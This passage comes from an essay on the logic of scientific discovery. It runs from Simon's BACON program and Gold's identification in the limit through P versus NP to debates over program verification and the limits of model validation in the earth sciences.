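For Mercury this is 1.704 × 4.401 = 7.50, and for Jupiter it is 6.250 × 1.200 = 7.50. The result is the same for Venus and the earth, so BACON proposes as a law that it is constant. This is equivalent to Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. By this law, Mars, at 1.524 times the earth's distance, should take about 687 days to orbit the sun, and it does.

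BACON formed only three new expressions in its search. Trying every combination of whole-number powers of D and P from −3 to 3 would mean testing 24 expressions, counting an expression and its reciprocal as one. The saving would be much larger with more columns or higher powers. The program contained no instruction to try D³/P², and its rules for when to divide and multiply did not refer to planets.

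The figures in its table are neater than Kepler's. His values for the six known planets, from 1618, give results between about 7.4 and 7.6 in the last column. BACON.4 has only a primitive ability to ignore noise, so somebody has to decide how much values can differ and still count as the same. If the tolerance is too tight, the program will miss Kepler's law, and if it is too loose, the program will report laws that aren't there.

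In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) call Kepler's third law a product of "pure Baconian induction", because no theory in his day determined the form of the relation. Newton's theory of gravitation, from which the law follows, came later. Kepler described a less direct route to the law. He had been looking for a connection between the planets' distances and their periods since the 1590s. He wrote that he thought of the right one on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a mistake in his calculation, and thought of it again on 15 May. The correct hypothesis at first failed a test because the test was faulty, as had also happened with the benzene ring in 1862.

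Other discoveries fit Bradshaw and colleagues' description better. In 1884 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, heard at a physics lecture about four lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, each with a definite wavelength. He found that all four wavelengths come from one formula,

364.56 × m² / (m² − 4) nanometres

with m equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. For m = 3, for example, it gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.2. The formula then correctly predicted further lines. Nobody could explain it until the physicist Niels Bohr did so about thirty years later. Balmer had no theory of the atom and had made none of the measurements. He had four numbers and looked for a pattern in them, which is what BACON does.

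BACON can also introduce a quantity that is missing from its table. Bradshaw and colleagues use an example from around 1760, when the Scottish chemist Joseph Black worked out what happens when someone mixes two liquids at different temperatures. If the liquids have masses m₁ and m₂ and starting temperatures t₁ and t₂, the final temperature t satisfies

c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂ = (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)t

Here c₁ and c₂ are what Black called specific heats, numbers that differ from one substance to another. Suppose equal masses of two liquids start at 60 and 0 degrees, and the hot one has twice the specific heat of the cold one. They settle at (2 × 60 + 1 × 0)/3 = 40 degrees, rather than the halfway point of 30.

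The experiments Black relied on were 25 to 35 years old, and other able people had failed to make sense of them. The experimenters' tables had columns for mass, volume and temperature but none for specific heat. BACON also starts without that column. It varies the temperatures, then the masses, then the substances. When changing the substance alters the result in a way that its existing columns cannot account for, it gives each substance its own number and finds that the same numbers work across mixtures.

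Prior assumptions make this search much shorter. BACON.5 has a built-in assumption that the law will treat the two liquids alike, so it immediately tries what it finds for one liquid on the other. Bradshaw and colleagues also sketch a version, not yet built, that would start by assuming that the total amount of heat stays the same. That would leave almost nothing to search for, and they remark that the law then looks so obvious that it is hard to see why eighteenth-century scientists had such trouble with it.

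### Fourteen people and two columns of numbers

A program's success shows that its rules are sufficient to find a law, but not that people find laws that way. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) tested whether they do by giving fourteen people BACON's task. They gave the participants figures equivalent to Kepler's for the distances and periods of the planets, and asked them to find a law that summarised the numbers. They did not label the variables or say where the numbers came from. They tape-recorded the participants at work so that they could follow the search as well as its result.

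Four of the fourteen found Kepler's law, that the period varies as the 3/2 power of the distance, and a fifth participant came very close. The recordings showed people searching mainly through possible mathematical functions, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Qin and Simon conclude that people with the intelligence needed to do well at a good university can rediscover the law under conditions "rather similar" to Kepler's. They also report that the successful participants used no special creative process, only the kinds of thinking used in ordinary problem solving.

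Only fourteen people took part, and nine of them did not get close. Still, the four who succeeded show that finding this law in these numbers doesn't require the genius Whewell would have expected. The claim that their conditions were similar to Kepler's is harder to accept, because they found the law in a laboratory exercise and Kepler needed more than twenty years. That may be partly because he was doing other things and calculating by hand, but it is also because nobody had given him two columns of numbers and told him that they contained a law.

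### Who chose the columns?

Before BACON runs, somebody has already chosen distance and period as the quantities that matter. No astronomer in Kepler's time could observe how far Jupiter is from the sun, although Simon and colleagues call both quantities observables. Kepler had to calculate that distance from Jupiter's positions in the sky, using Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the sun. An astronomer who believed that everything goes round the earth would have had no reason to tabulate distances from the sun. So a theory had supplied one of the law's two variables, even if, as Bradshaw and colleagues say, no theory of the day determined the law's form.

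The choice of columns can also produce errors that the program has no way of detecting. Simon and colleagues describe how BACON.4 finds the ideal gas law,

pV/nT = 8.32

where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas and T its temperature. The program first keeps n at 1 and T at 300 and discovers that pV is always 2,496. As a precaution, it states this law together with the conditions that all the observations shared, and then it varies the temperature. Suppose instead that the experimenters never thought of recording temperature and always worked in a laboratory at 300 degrees on the absolute scale. BACON would announce that pV is 2,496 for this amount of gas, without mentioning temperature. Every row in the table would confirm it. On the first day that the laboratory was at 330 degrees, pV would be about 2,746.

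Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher of science, made a more general form of this objection in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, a computer cannot devise new concepts because it is confined to those in its programmers' language. BACON did arrive at specific heat without being given a column for it, but it calculated the values from columns it already had and attached them to names it already had, such as "mercury". That method is not enough to reach the particle theory of gases, the kind of theory that was already a problem for the generators.

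Simon and colleagues concede something close to this when they discuss chemistry. From the weights and volumes of gases, BACON.4 works out that water contains two units of hydrogen to one of oxygen, and that the oxygen unit weighs sixteen times as much as a hydrogen unit. They say the program hasn't thereby discovered the atomic theory of how water forms, although they find it hard to say exactly what is missing. They suggest that a program with an atomic theory would need to represent atoms internally and have ways of rearranging them into molecules.

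In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) use BACON as one example in a broader criticism of artificial intelligence research. They argue that much of this research started from representations that people had written by hand, and so left out how people make sense of a mass of raw information. They hold that perceiving a situation and thinking about it cannot be separated even in principle, because a representation has to be built up to suit the context. They therefore reject the possible defence that another program could handle perception later and pass the results on. Kepler's work gives them some support, since his ideas about a force from the sun influenced what he calculated, and his calculations in turn changed his ideas.

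Douglas Lenat's program AM, written in the 1970s to look for interesting mathematical concepts, shows how much a language can contribute to discovery. It began with about 115 concepts from set theory and hundreds of rules for judging and modifying them. In about an hour of computing time it arrived at the whole numbers, arithmetic and prime numbers, and it conjectured that every even number is the sum of two primes. Simon and colleagues examined AM and decided that, in general, Lenat had not tailored its rules to the concepts it found. Lenat gave much of the credit to the programming language. In a 1984 paper with John Seely Brown, he explained that AM made small changes to short programs written in Lisp, and that Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a meaningful program often produces another meaningful one. The space of hypotheses that AM searched was therefore unusually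 rich in good ones.

Simon had several replies to this criticism. In the 1981 paper he and his colleagues admit that BACON and AM do not gather data, design experiments or invent instruments, and that neither had discovered anything new to science. Until a program did, they say, people could claim that its programmers had somehow supplied the knowledge it needed. They know of no formal way to judge that claim, so they recommend checking the program for assumptions that serve only to produce the desired result. BACON.4 does well on this test. Its four main rules of thumb are the same for planets, gases and electric circuits, and Simon's team had developed the early versions mainly on other laws, including Kepler's, before BACON found Black's. Later programs did make new discoveries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions publishable results in astronomy, cancer research and ecology.

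Human discoverers also rely on what others supply. Balmer got his four wavelengths from a lecture, and Black took his data from a textbook. Neither man made a discovery if discoverers must also choose and measure the variables themselves. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) argues that discovery is incremental, so anyone explaining a discovery must take everything before it as given and explain only the next step. On this view, BACON cannot be faulted for starting from Copernicus's arrangement of the planets, since Kepler started there too.

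Simon also denied that choosing the problem and the representation is a different kind of activity. He listed formulating problems, inventing representations and designing instruments among the tasks of science, and held that people do them all by heuristic search, each in its own space. His evidence included his own career. In 1935, as a student, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities. His economics course had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same benefit. He found nobody who thought about the decision that way, and couldn't see how anyone would measure the benefits. People wanted more money for whatever their own department did. The surprise gave him a new problem, how people make decisions when they cannot calculate the best one, which he said occupied him for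 the next fifty-two years.

This resembles Hanson's account, since the inquiry begins with a surprise, and a surprise depends on having expected something else. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had built a similar program, KEKADA, which simulates the research in which the biochemist Hans Krebs found how the body makes urea. When a result does not match its expectations, the program looks for an explanation. Simon thought its rules of thumb were quite close to the ones he had used in Milwaukee. But he admitted that nobody had yet worked out what the program would need to make his discovery, and that he was being vague on this point.

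Simon's reply therefore does least to answer the strongest part of the objection. Before a program can search for a better representation, somebody has to describe the space of representations it will search. Simon could answer that people also start with representations from their education and from earlier science. This is true, but it leaves open whether the right one is among them. He also acknowledged that suitable data are hard to find. He compared finding them to catching the rabbit, the first step in a recipe for rabbit stew, and said he had come across such data only once in his own work in the social sciences.

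## 1963 to 1987: when the ability to check gives the ability to find

Simon's programs could find only hypotheses that their rules could express, and he left open whether the right one would be among them. If it is, and there is a reliable way to test each candidate, finding it takes no insight. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold worked out the mathematics of such searches in the 1960s.

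### Learning by enumeration

Suppose a lamp flashes red or green in a pattern that repeats forever. A learner, either a person or a program, sees one flash at a time and guesses the pattern after each, but nobody says whether the guess is right.

The learner can put every possible pattern on one list, with shorter patterns first and red before green: R, G, RR, RG, GR, GG, RRR, RRG and so on. The list never ends, but each pattern has a definite place on it. In learning by enumeration, the learner guesses the first pattern on the list that agrees with all the flashes so far, keeps that guess until a flash contradicts it, and then moves down the list to the next pattern that agrees with every flash seen.

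If the lamp's pattern is RRGRRR, the first nine flashes are R R G R R R R R G, and the learner makes five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Adopted after flash | Contradicted by flash |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 3 |
| RRG | 3 | 6 |
| RRGR | 6 | 7 |
| RRGRR | 7 | 8 |
| RRGRRR | 8 | none |

RRGRRR is the 71st pattern on the list. The learner tries four of the 70 patterns ahead of it and skips the other 66 because they contradict flashes it has already seen.

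The method works for any repeating pattern because every such pattern is somewhere on the list. If the correct pattern is nth, at most n − 1 wrong patterns come before it, and each of them fails to match the lamp at some flash. Once all those flashes have come, the learner has dropped every wrong pattern ahead of the correct one and conjectures the correct one. That pattern matches every later flash, so the learner never changes its conjecture again.

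Gold called this kind of success identification in the limit. A learner identifies a class of hypotheses in the limit if, whichever member of the class is true, the learner makes only finitely many wrong conjectures and then keeps a correct one forever. Gold was interested in how anyone could learn a language. The abstract of his 1967 paper, in the *Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography*, starts with a class of possible languages and a way of giving the learner information about one of them.

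The class matters because success with a single hypothesis is trivial. A learner who always says "RRGRRR" is right about this lamp from the first flash but wrong about nearly every other lamp. So *Formal vs Natural part3*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, defines learnability as a property of a whole class of languages.

### Settling without knowing it

Identification in the limit doesn't require the learner to know when it has settled, and the learner watching the lamp can't know. Its conjecture after eight flashes is right and agrees with everything it has seen, but so did its wrong conjecture, RRG, after five. However many flashes it has watched, some longer pattern agrees with all of them and differs at the next.

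Gold contrasted this with finite identification, in which the learner must announce after finitely many steps that it has the answer, as Wikipedia's *Language identification in the limit* explains. The learner usually needs extra knowledge to do this. If it had known that the pattern was at most six flashes long, it could have announced RRGRRR at the eighth flash, because no other pattern of six or fewer flashes fits all eight.

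Without such knowledge, the guarantee is of limited practical use. If an engineer's list includes a correct model of her bridge, she will eventually adopt a correct one and keep it, but she can't tell from the guarantee whether she has done so yet.

### Kelly's answer to Popper

Learning by enumeration is nevertheless a mechanical method of discovery. The learner starts with no idea of the lamp's pattern and finds the right one without anything like Whewell's "happy thought". This is a counterexample to the bolder of Popper's two claims, that how people arrive at hypotheses cannot be analyzed logically.

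In *The Logic of Discovery* (1987), the American philosopher Kevin Kelly called the traditional philosophical arguments for ignoring the logic of discovery "bankrupt". He held that any interesting defence of ignoring it must consider the theory of computation.

Popper thought that testing hypotheses was a matter for logic. Suppose that a program can carry out the tests in some field, and that the field's hypotheses can be written as strings of symbols. A second program can then generate the strings in order and pass each one to the first. Together, the two programs make a machine for discovery. Someone who thinks that discovery in that field can't be mechanical must show either that no program can list the hypotheses or that no program can test them. Einstein's remark about intuition, which Popper relied on, isn't relevant to either question.

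The machine uses nothing that Popper rejected, since it only makes conjectures and tries to refute them, without any principle of induction.

A follower of Popper can object that somebody had to guess the list. Miller, in *Machine Guessing I*, argues that learning procedures "have themselves been guessed to be congenial to the task", and that logic only helps to eliminate bad guesses. In the lamp example, the guess is that the flashes repeat. Miller is right that the method depends on this guess and can't justify it. But this one guess replaces infinitely many, and whoever made it did not have to think of RRGRRR. Popper's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that somebody has to conceive the space of hypotheses but not each hypothesis in it.

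Kelly accepted that inquiry starts from assumptions. The *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1998) notes that his later book treats them as given in advance for a particular inquiry, and calls his attitude neo-Kantian.

Kelly's defence of fallible methods resembles Reichenbach's wager on induction. On his university web page, he writes that a procedure is justified by a proof that no other method could do better. Since a longer pattern always remains possible, no method can identify every repeating pattern and also be guaranteed never to revise its answer. The lack of such a guarantee is therefore no criticism of learning by enumeration.

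### Twelve days and 32,000 years

A method that is certain to succeed may still be too slow to use. Suppose the hypotheses are formulas written with ten different symbols, and a computer can test one formula every microsecond. Testing all 10¹² strings of twelve symbols would take a million seconds, or about 12 days. Testing all 10¹⁸ strings of eighteen symbols would take about 32,000 years.

Each extra symbol multiplies the time by ten, so a computer a thousand times as fast could test strings only three symbols longer in the same time. It would take 12 days to test all the strings of fifteen symbols and 32 years to test all those of eighteen. The search is practical for short laws. Kepler's third law concerns the quantity D×D×D÷P÷P, which has nine symbols, and the original computer could try every string of nine in 17 minutes.

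A microsecond may be enough to compare a formula with a table of numbers, but chemists needed years to test the benzene ring. If each test took one day in a laboratory, trying every string of twelve symbols would take 2.7 billion years.

The time depends on how many answers are correct, too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, analyse a searcher who has a perfect checker and picks strings at random until the checker accepts one. If |S| is the number of possible strings and |A| the number of correct ones, the searcher needs on average

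|S| / |A|

tries. With one correct string among 10¹², that is a trillion tries. If a thousand of the strings are correct, it falls to a billion, and the search takes about a quarter of an hour instead of 12 days. Someone who wants any odd number needs only two tries on average, since half of all whole numbers are odd.

Heuristic search of Simon's kind can also shorten the work enormously, as when BACON reached Kepler's law after forming three expressions. But somebody must find rules of thumb that suit the problem, and they may not exist. A general method for turning any quick way of checking answers into a quick way of finding them would be much better. The most famous open question in computer science is whether such a method exists.

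### P and NP

Computer scientists call a method quick if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. Trying every string fails this standard, because each extra symbol multiplies the time by ten.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that some method always answers quickly. It defines NP as the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that anyone can check quickly, and no certificate can make a false yes pass. For example, "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP (for grids of any size), because a correctly filled grid is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since someone who can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits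 of Knowledge* (2023), most researchers suspect that the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

The definition of NP covers only yes answers, which makes a great difference in practice. Eurasia Review gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data can confirm the length by adding up the distances, so the route is a certificate that a trip of that length exists, but it doesn't show that there is no shorter one. Proving that took researchers until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one processor.

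Finding such routes is called the travelling salesman problem. The yes-or-no version, deciding whether there is a route within a given length, is NP-complete, so a quick method for solving every case of it would provide a quick method for every problem in NP.

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no quick method solves every case of the travelling salesman problem or any other NP-complete problem. Being able to check a solution quickly would not guarantee being able to find one quickly. A search that works well on one kind of problem would always depend partly on the structure of that problem.

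Such a proof would concern the hardest cases. People could still solve some very large cases of an NP-complete problem, as the Swedish tour shows. The proof also would not show that every problem in NP is hard. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it was also in P.

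P ≠ NP would also imply nothing about questions whose answers take a long time to check, such as whether a diet benefits the general population. These questions are not in NP, because checking an answer requires an experiment rather than a calculation.

If P = NP were true instead, the shortcut might be too slow to use. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) quotes Nicky Mouha, formerly a cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, as saying that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. A method whose time grows with the hundredth power of the input's length counts as quick under the definition used in P = NP, but it could take 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of ten symbols.

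*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, distinguishes the formal conjecture from the looser idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently check. It argues that artificial intelligence and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people hoped P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. This can happen even if P ≠ NP, because the cases people want solved may be easier than the worst ones.

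AI systems have also begun to produce results close to the formal question. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster methods for 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. If the methods are correct, they refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially. The claimed time grows more slowly than exponentially, but not slowly enough to put 3-SAT in P. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis would examine OpenAI's proof.

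In November the two companies published proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, and Valiant conjectured that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and says researchers have considered it a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. Anthropic's paper states that it does not resolve P versus NP, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. When Anthropic published its proof, a proof-checking program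 had accepted it, but no human mathematician had checked it.

### The two conditions

Checking can replace insight, even slowly, only under two conditions. The learner must be able to express the right hypothesis, so that it is on the list. The learner must also have a decisive test, which eventually rejects every wrong hypothesis and never rejects the right one.

Suppose the lamp shows one red flash and a green, then two reds and a green, then three reds and a green, and so on. This sequence never repeats, so it isn't on the learner's list. Every conjecture will fail, and the learner will keep replacing them forever. It can't tell that this is happening, because a learner that is about to succeed also replaces its conjectures.

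No list of rules can predict every lamp, although adding more rules would handle this one. For any program that always makes a prediction about the next flash, somebody can build a lamp that runs the same program and then shows the other colour. The lamp follows a rule that a computer can calculate, yet the program gets every flash wrong. Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Carnap's plan for a general logic of induction. What a learner can discover thus depends on the language in which it states its hypotheses. Kelly (1988), in *Theory Discovery and the Hypothesis Language*, proved twelve theorems about which discovery problems are solvable in which languages. In science, the right hypothesis may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

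The second condition can fail even when the list is complete. Gold considered learners who receive only positive examples, such as a child who hears correct sentences but is never told which sentences are incorrect. For example, suppose an unknown set of whole numbers is either finite or contains every whole number, and a teacher names its members one at a time.

The teacher begins by repeating the number 1. A learner who can identify every finite set must eventually conjecture the set containing only 1. The teacher then adds 2, and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner conjectures the set of those two, then adds 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the teacher names every whole number, but the learner keeps returning to finite sets and never settles on the right answer. So no learner can identify both every finite set and the set of all whole numbers, because examples from the correct set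 can never contradict a hypothesis that includes too much. If the teacher instead goes through all the whole numbers and says whether each one belongs, every wrong hypothesis eventually fails and learning by enumeration works.

The chemists' tests of benzene were not decisive either. A learner that had only the counts of compounds would have kept the ring or the prism, whichever came first on its list. A learner that accepted the laboratory reports of 1862 would have rejected the ring and returned to it only if somebody corrected the reports.

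## 1979 to 2006: what proofs and tests leave open about the world

Chemists had to test the benzene ring by experiment, but programmers can prove things about a program, which is more decisive. A single proof can cover every pair of inputs to a program that adds two 32-bit numbers, whereas a computer trying a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to test all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

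Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed in the 1940s how to prove a small program correct, according to McCarthy (1989) in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. By the 1970s program verification was a field of its own. Its practitioners write a specification, a formal statement of what a program should do, and then prove that any system that obeys the program will satisfy it. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, called programming an exact science, in which people can in principle deduce from a program's text every consequence of running it (quoted in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, Philosophy of Computer Science).

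### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification would fail. Their main argument was that even in mathematics a proof alone doesn't establish much. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. In another case, American and Japanese topologists had proofs of contradictory results. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. De Millo and colleagues concluded that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain it to colleagues, referee it, restate it and use it in other work.

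A proof about a program gets none of this attention, because it is long and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer with a 300-line program and a 20,000-line verification of it. They thought nobody would read the verification, so anyone who believed it would be doing so on faith.

This argument has held up poorly, because computers are good at reading 20,000 dull lines. W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist, made a similar point in one of the letters the journal printed that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. He wrote that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and that programmers simply trust the compiler. By 2005 the mathematician Georges Gonthier had a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that an automatic verifier would reject every real program of any size. But in 2009 Australian researchers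 finished a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code.

They gave less space to another objection, which has held up much better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal, and no proof covers it. Joshua Turner, who worked for a life insurer, developed the point in his letter. A verifier can only compare a program with a specification that somebody has encoded for the machine, and Turner thought this encoding was itself another program, with its own mistakes.

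Maurer agreed. He separated program correctness (whether the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (whether the specification is what the users wanted) and held that people can prove only program correctness. A verified program might still send a customer a check for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. He still thought the proof was worth having, since any remaining bugs would be errors in the specification.

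That is a large benefit only if the other errors do much damage. Richard Hill, of A.C. Nielsen in Switzerland, wrote that testing had always been able to find the serious coding errors he met, whereas a wrong specification often meant rewriting the system. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 per cent of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing programs, and only 17 per cent of that time on emergency fixes and routine debugging. The survey is weaker support than he suggests, because much of the rest went on improvements that users may not have wanted at the specification stage.

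De Millo and colleagues replied to the letters that there was no objective evidence that proofs were as good as ordinary testing at removing errors. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who had written in to defend proofs, later complained in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* that they had set up a false choice between sensible engineering that ignored verification and a wholly unrealistic idea of verification. He said that only the most naive supporters of verification held that idea, though he admitted that there had been quite a few of them.

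### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the system's designers had not foreseen.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a physicians' conference on preventing nuclear war, Smith (1985) argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers always work from a model that keeps some features of the world and leaves out others, and they write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. Traffic lights, for example, rely on a model in which vehicles contain a certain amount of metal and cross a junction in a certain time. Bicycles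 often have too little iron to set off the detectors, and Smith once saw the cross-light turn green when a tractor was only halfway across.

A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the specification. Suppose the designers at Thule had specified that the system must raise the alarm whenever it received strong echoes from above the horizon, because in their model only missiles produced such echoes. A program could meet this specification and still raise the alarm at every moonrise. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" and call what they prove "relative consistency".

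He also gives an arithmetical example. A programmer specifies that, given a number C, a program must return numbers A and B such that A × B = C, and proves that it does. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If she then rules out 1, it may return −1 and −14. A single run exposes each mistake, because she can see that these aren't the factors she meant. Smith grants that trying to construct a proof often reveals such mistakes too, because it forces people to spell out their model.

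It would have been much harder to notice that the moon was missing from the model. Designers build a simulation from the same model, so if they had left out the moon there too, the system would have passed every simulated night. Smith says that people usually accept a program because it has worked in its real setting for a substantial time, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. Some systems never get that experience, such as the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that the United States was then planning. It would have needed at least ten million lines of code, and its only realistic test would have been a nuclear attack.

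Smith says that no theory covers the relation between a model and the world. Formal methods do lack such a theory, but people can still learn about the relation without one. He mentions a robot that builds a three-dimensional model of a wheel on a conveyor belt and then reaches for the wheel. If the model is wrong, the claw closes in the wrong place, and the robot's sensors can detect that.

### A proof about a machine

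Smith was mainly concerned with the world outside the computer. The philosopher James Fetzer pointed out that the computer is a physical object too. *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes algorithms from programs. Algorithms are logical structures and so suitable for deductive proof, while programs are what he calls causal models of those structures. He concludes that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

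People can prove that an adding program returns 4 when given 2 and 2. In binary, 4 is 100. If a cosmic ray flips the middle digit in the computer's memory, the result becomes 110, which is 6. The proof is still valid, but the machine has given the wrong answer.

Ten verification researchers protested in a letter to the journal. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since the field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. In a reply printed with their letter, Fetzer called them the Gang of Ten. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to physical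 systems but isn't conclusive. He denied having called verification useless. His point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

By this stage the two sides disagreed mostly about what people in the field had promised. Hoare's remark about an exact science supports Fetzer's reading, but Hoare had also said that the reliability of the electronics would limit people's confidence in a verified program. The same limit applies to any engineering calculation. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge can't deduce that the steel is sound, so the steel needs to be inspected too, but the calculation is still worth doing. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that Fetzer's argument works only against people who would give up testing.

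Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues that the claim of impossibility is false even for a real program on real hardware. If the specification is true whatever happens, a one-step proof shows that the program satisfies it. This refutes the claim as Fetzer worded it, but we learn nothing from such a proof about what the program will do.

The wording also mattered outside the journals. Researchers at Britain's defence ministry designed the Viper microprocessor for safety-critical uses and intended from the start to have it formally verified. Avra Cohn, who worked on the verification at Cambridge, warned readers in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) to watch for products sold as "mathematically proved", possibly with the implication that they could not fail. In 1991 a company that had licensed Viper sued the ministry, partly over the claim that the design had been proved correct,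 but the company went out of business before the case came to court.

In 2011, computer scientists at the University of Utah produced better evidence of what a relative guarantee is worth. They gave randomly generated C programs to a range of compilers and found errors in all of them, including CompCert, whose central stages have a machine-checked proof. They found errors in the central stages of every other compiler but none in CompCert's, so the proof had removed a whole class of error. The errors they did find in CompCert were in places the proof did not cover. Two of them occurred because the proof's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. Maurer's prediction that the remaining errors would be in the specification was therefore nearly right, but it omitted the model of the machine.

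### Two models of an aquifer

CompCert's developers could correct their description of the processor by reading the manual, but most of nature has no such manual. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean "show to be true", which is more than program verifiers claim for their proofs. They say that observations that agree with a model's predictions only partially confirm it.

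They give several reasons. As Popper pointed out, a true prediction does not prove the theory behind it. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect the result. People have only incomplete access to natural phenomena, and a different model could always have produced the same results.

A simple case of groundwater illustrates the last of these. Suppose that rain soaks into a ridge and flows underground towards a river. The flow through each square metre of rock equals the rock's permeability multiplied by the slope of the water table. A modeller measures the slope in a row of wells and finds that it drops 1 metre in every 100. Two models fit:

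| | Slow model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Permeability (metres a day) | 1 | 2 |
| Flow (cubic metres a day through each square metre) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Slope of the water table | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Speed of the water, if a quarter of the rock is pores (metres a day) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Time to travel 300 metres | 20 years | 10 years |

In the fast model the rock is twice as permeable and twice as much water flows through it, so both models give the same water levels. Measurements from any number of wells along that line will therefore fit both models equally. But if somebody has buried waste 300 metres from a drinking well, the models' predictions of when it will reach the well differ by ten years.

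A different measurement could decide between them. If she put dye into the ground 30 metres from a well, it should reach the well in about one year under the fast model and two under the slow one. Even then, a farmer might later start pumping nearby, or the climate might become drier, and the water would no longer flow as it had during the test. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that people can evaluate such models only in relative terms, that the models' predictive value is always open to question, and that they are mainly useful as aids to thought.

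This conclusion depends partly on a sense of "verify" so demanding that nobody has verified that the sun will rise tomorrow. Rykiel (1996) found similar confusion among ecologists, who variously held that validating models is essential, that it is possible, that it is impossible, and that people can only invalidate them. Much of this disagreement is over words. Somebody who wants to know whether the waste will arrive within fifteen years needs only a model that is accurate about that, not a true one. The two aquifer models are still a problem for her, because they fit the well levels equally closely but disagree on this question.

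Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, divide the problem much as Maurer divided software correctness. They argue that people can be highly confident that a program solves its equations properly, and that the main difficulty is showing that the equations describe the physical event.

### The best of a bad lot

The dye test can show that the fast model is better than the slow one, but not that either is right, because the water may behave in a way that the modeller hasn't thought of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen generalized this point in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) to argue against inference to the best explanation, which was Harman's way of choosing among the too many hypotheses that fit Hanson's schema. Scientists can compare only the hypotheses they have, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, they must already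 believe that the truth is probably among the hypotheses they are comparing.

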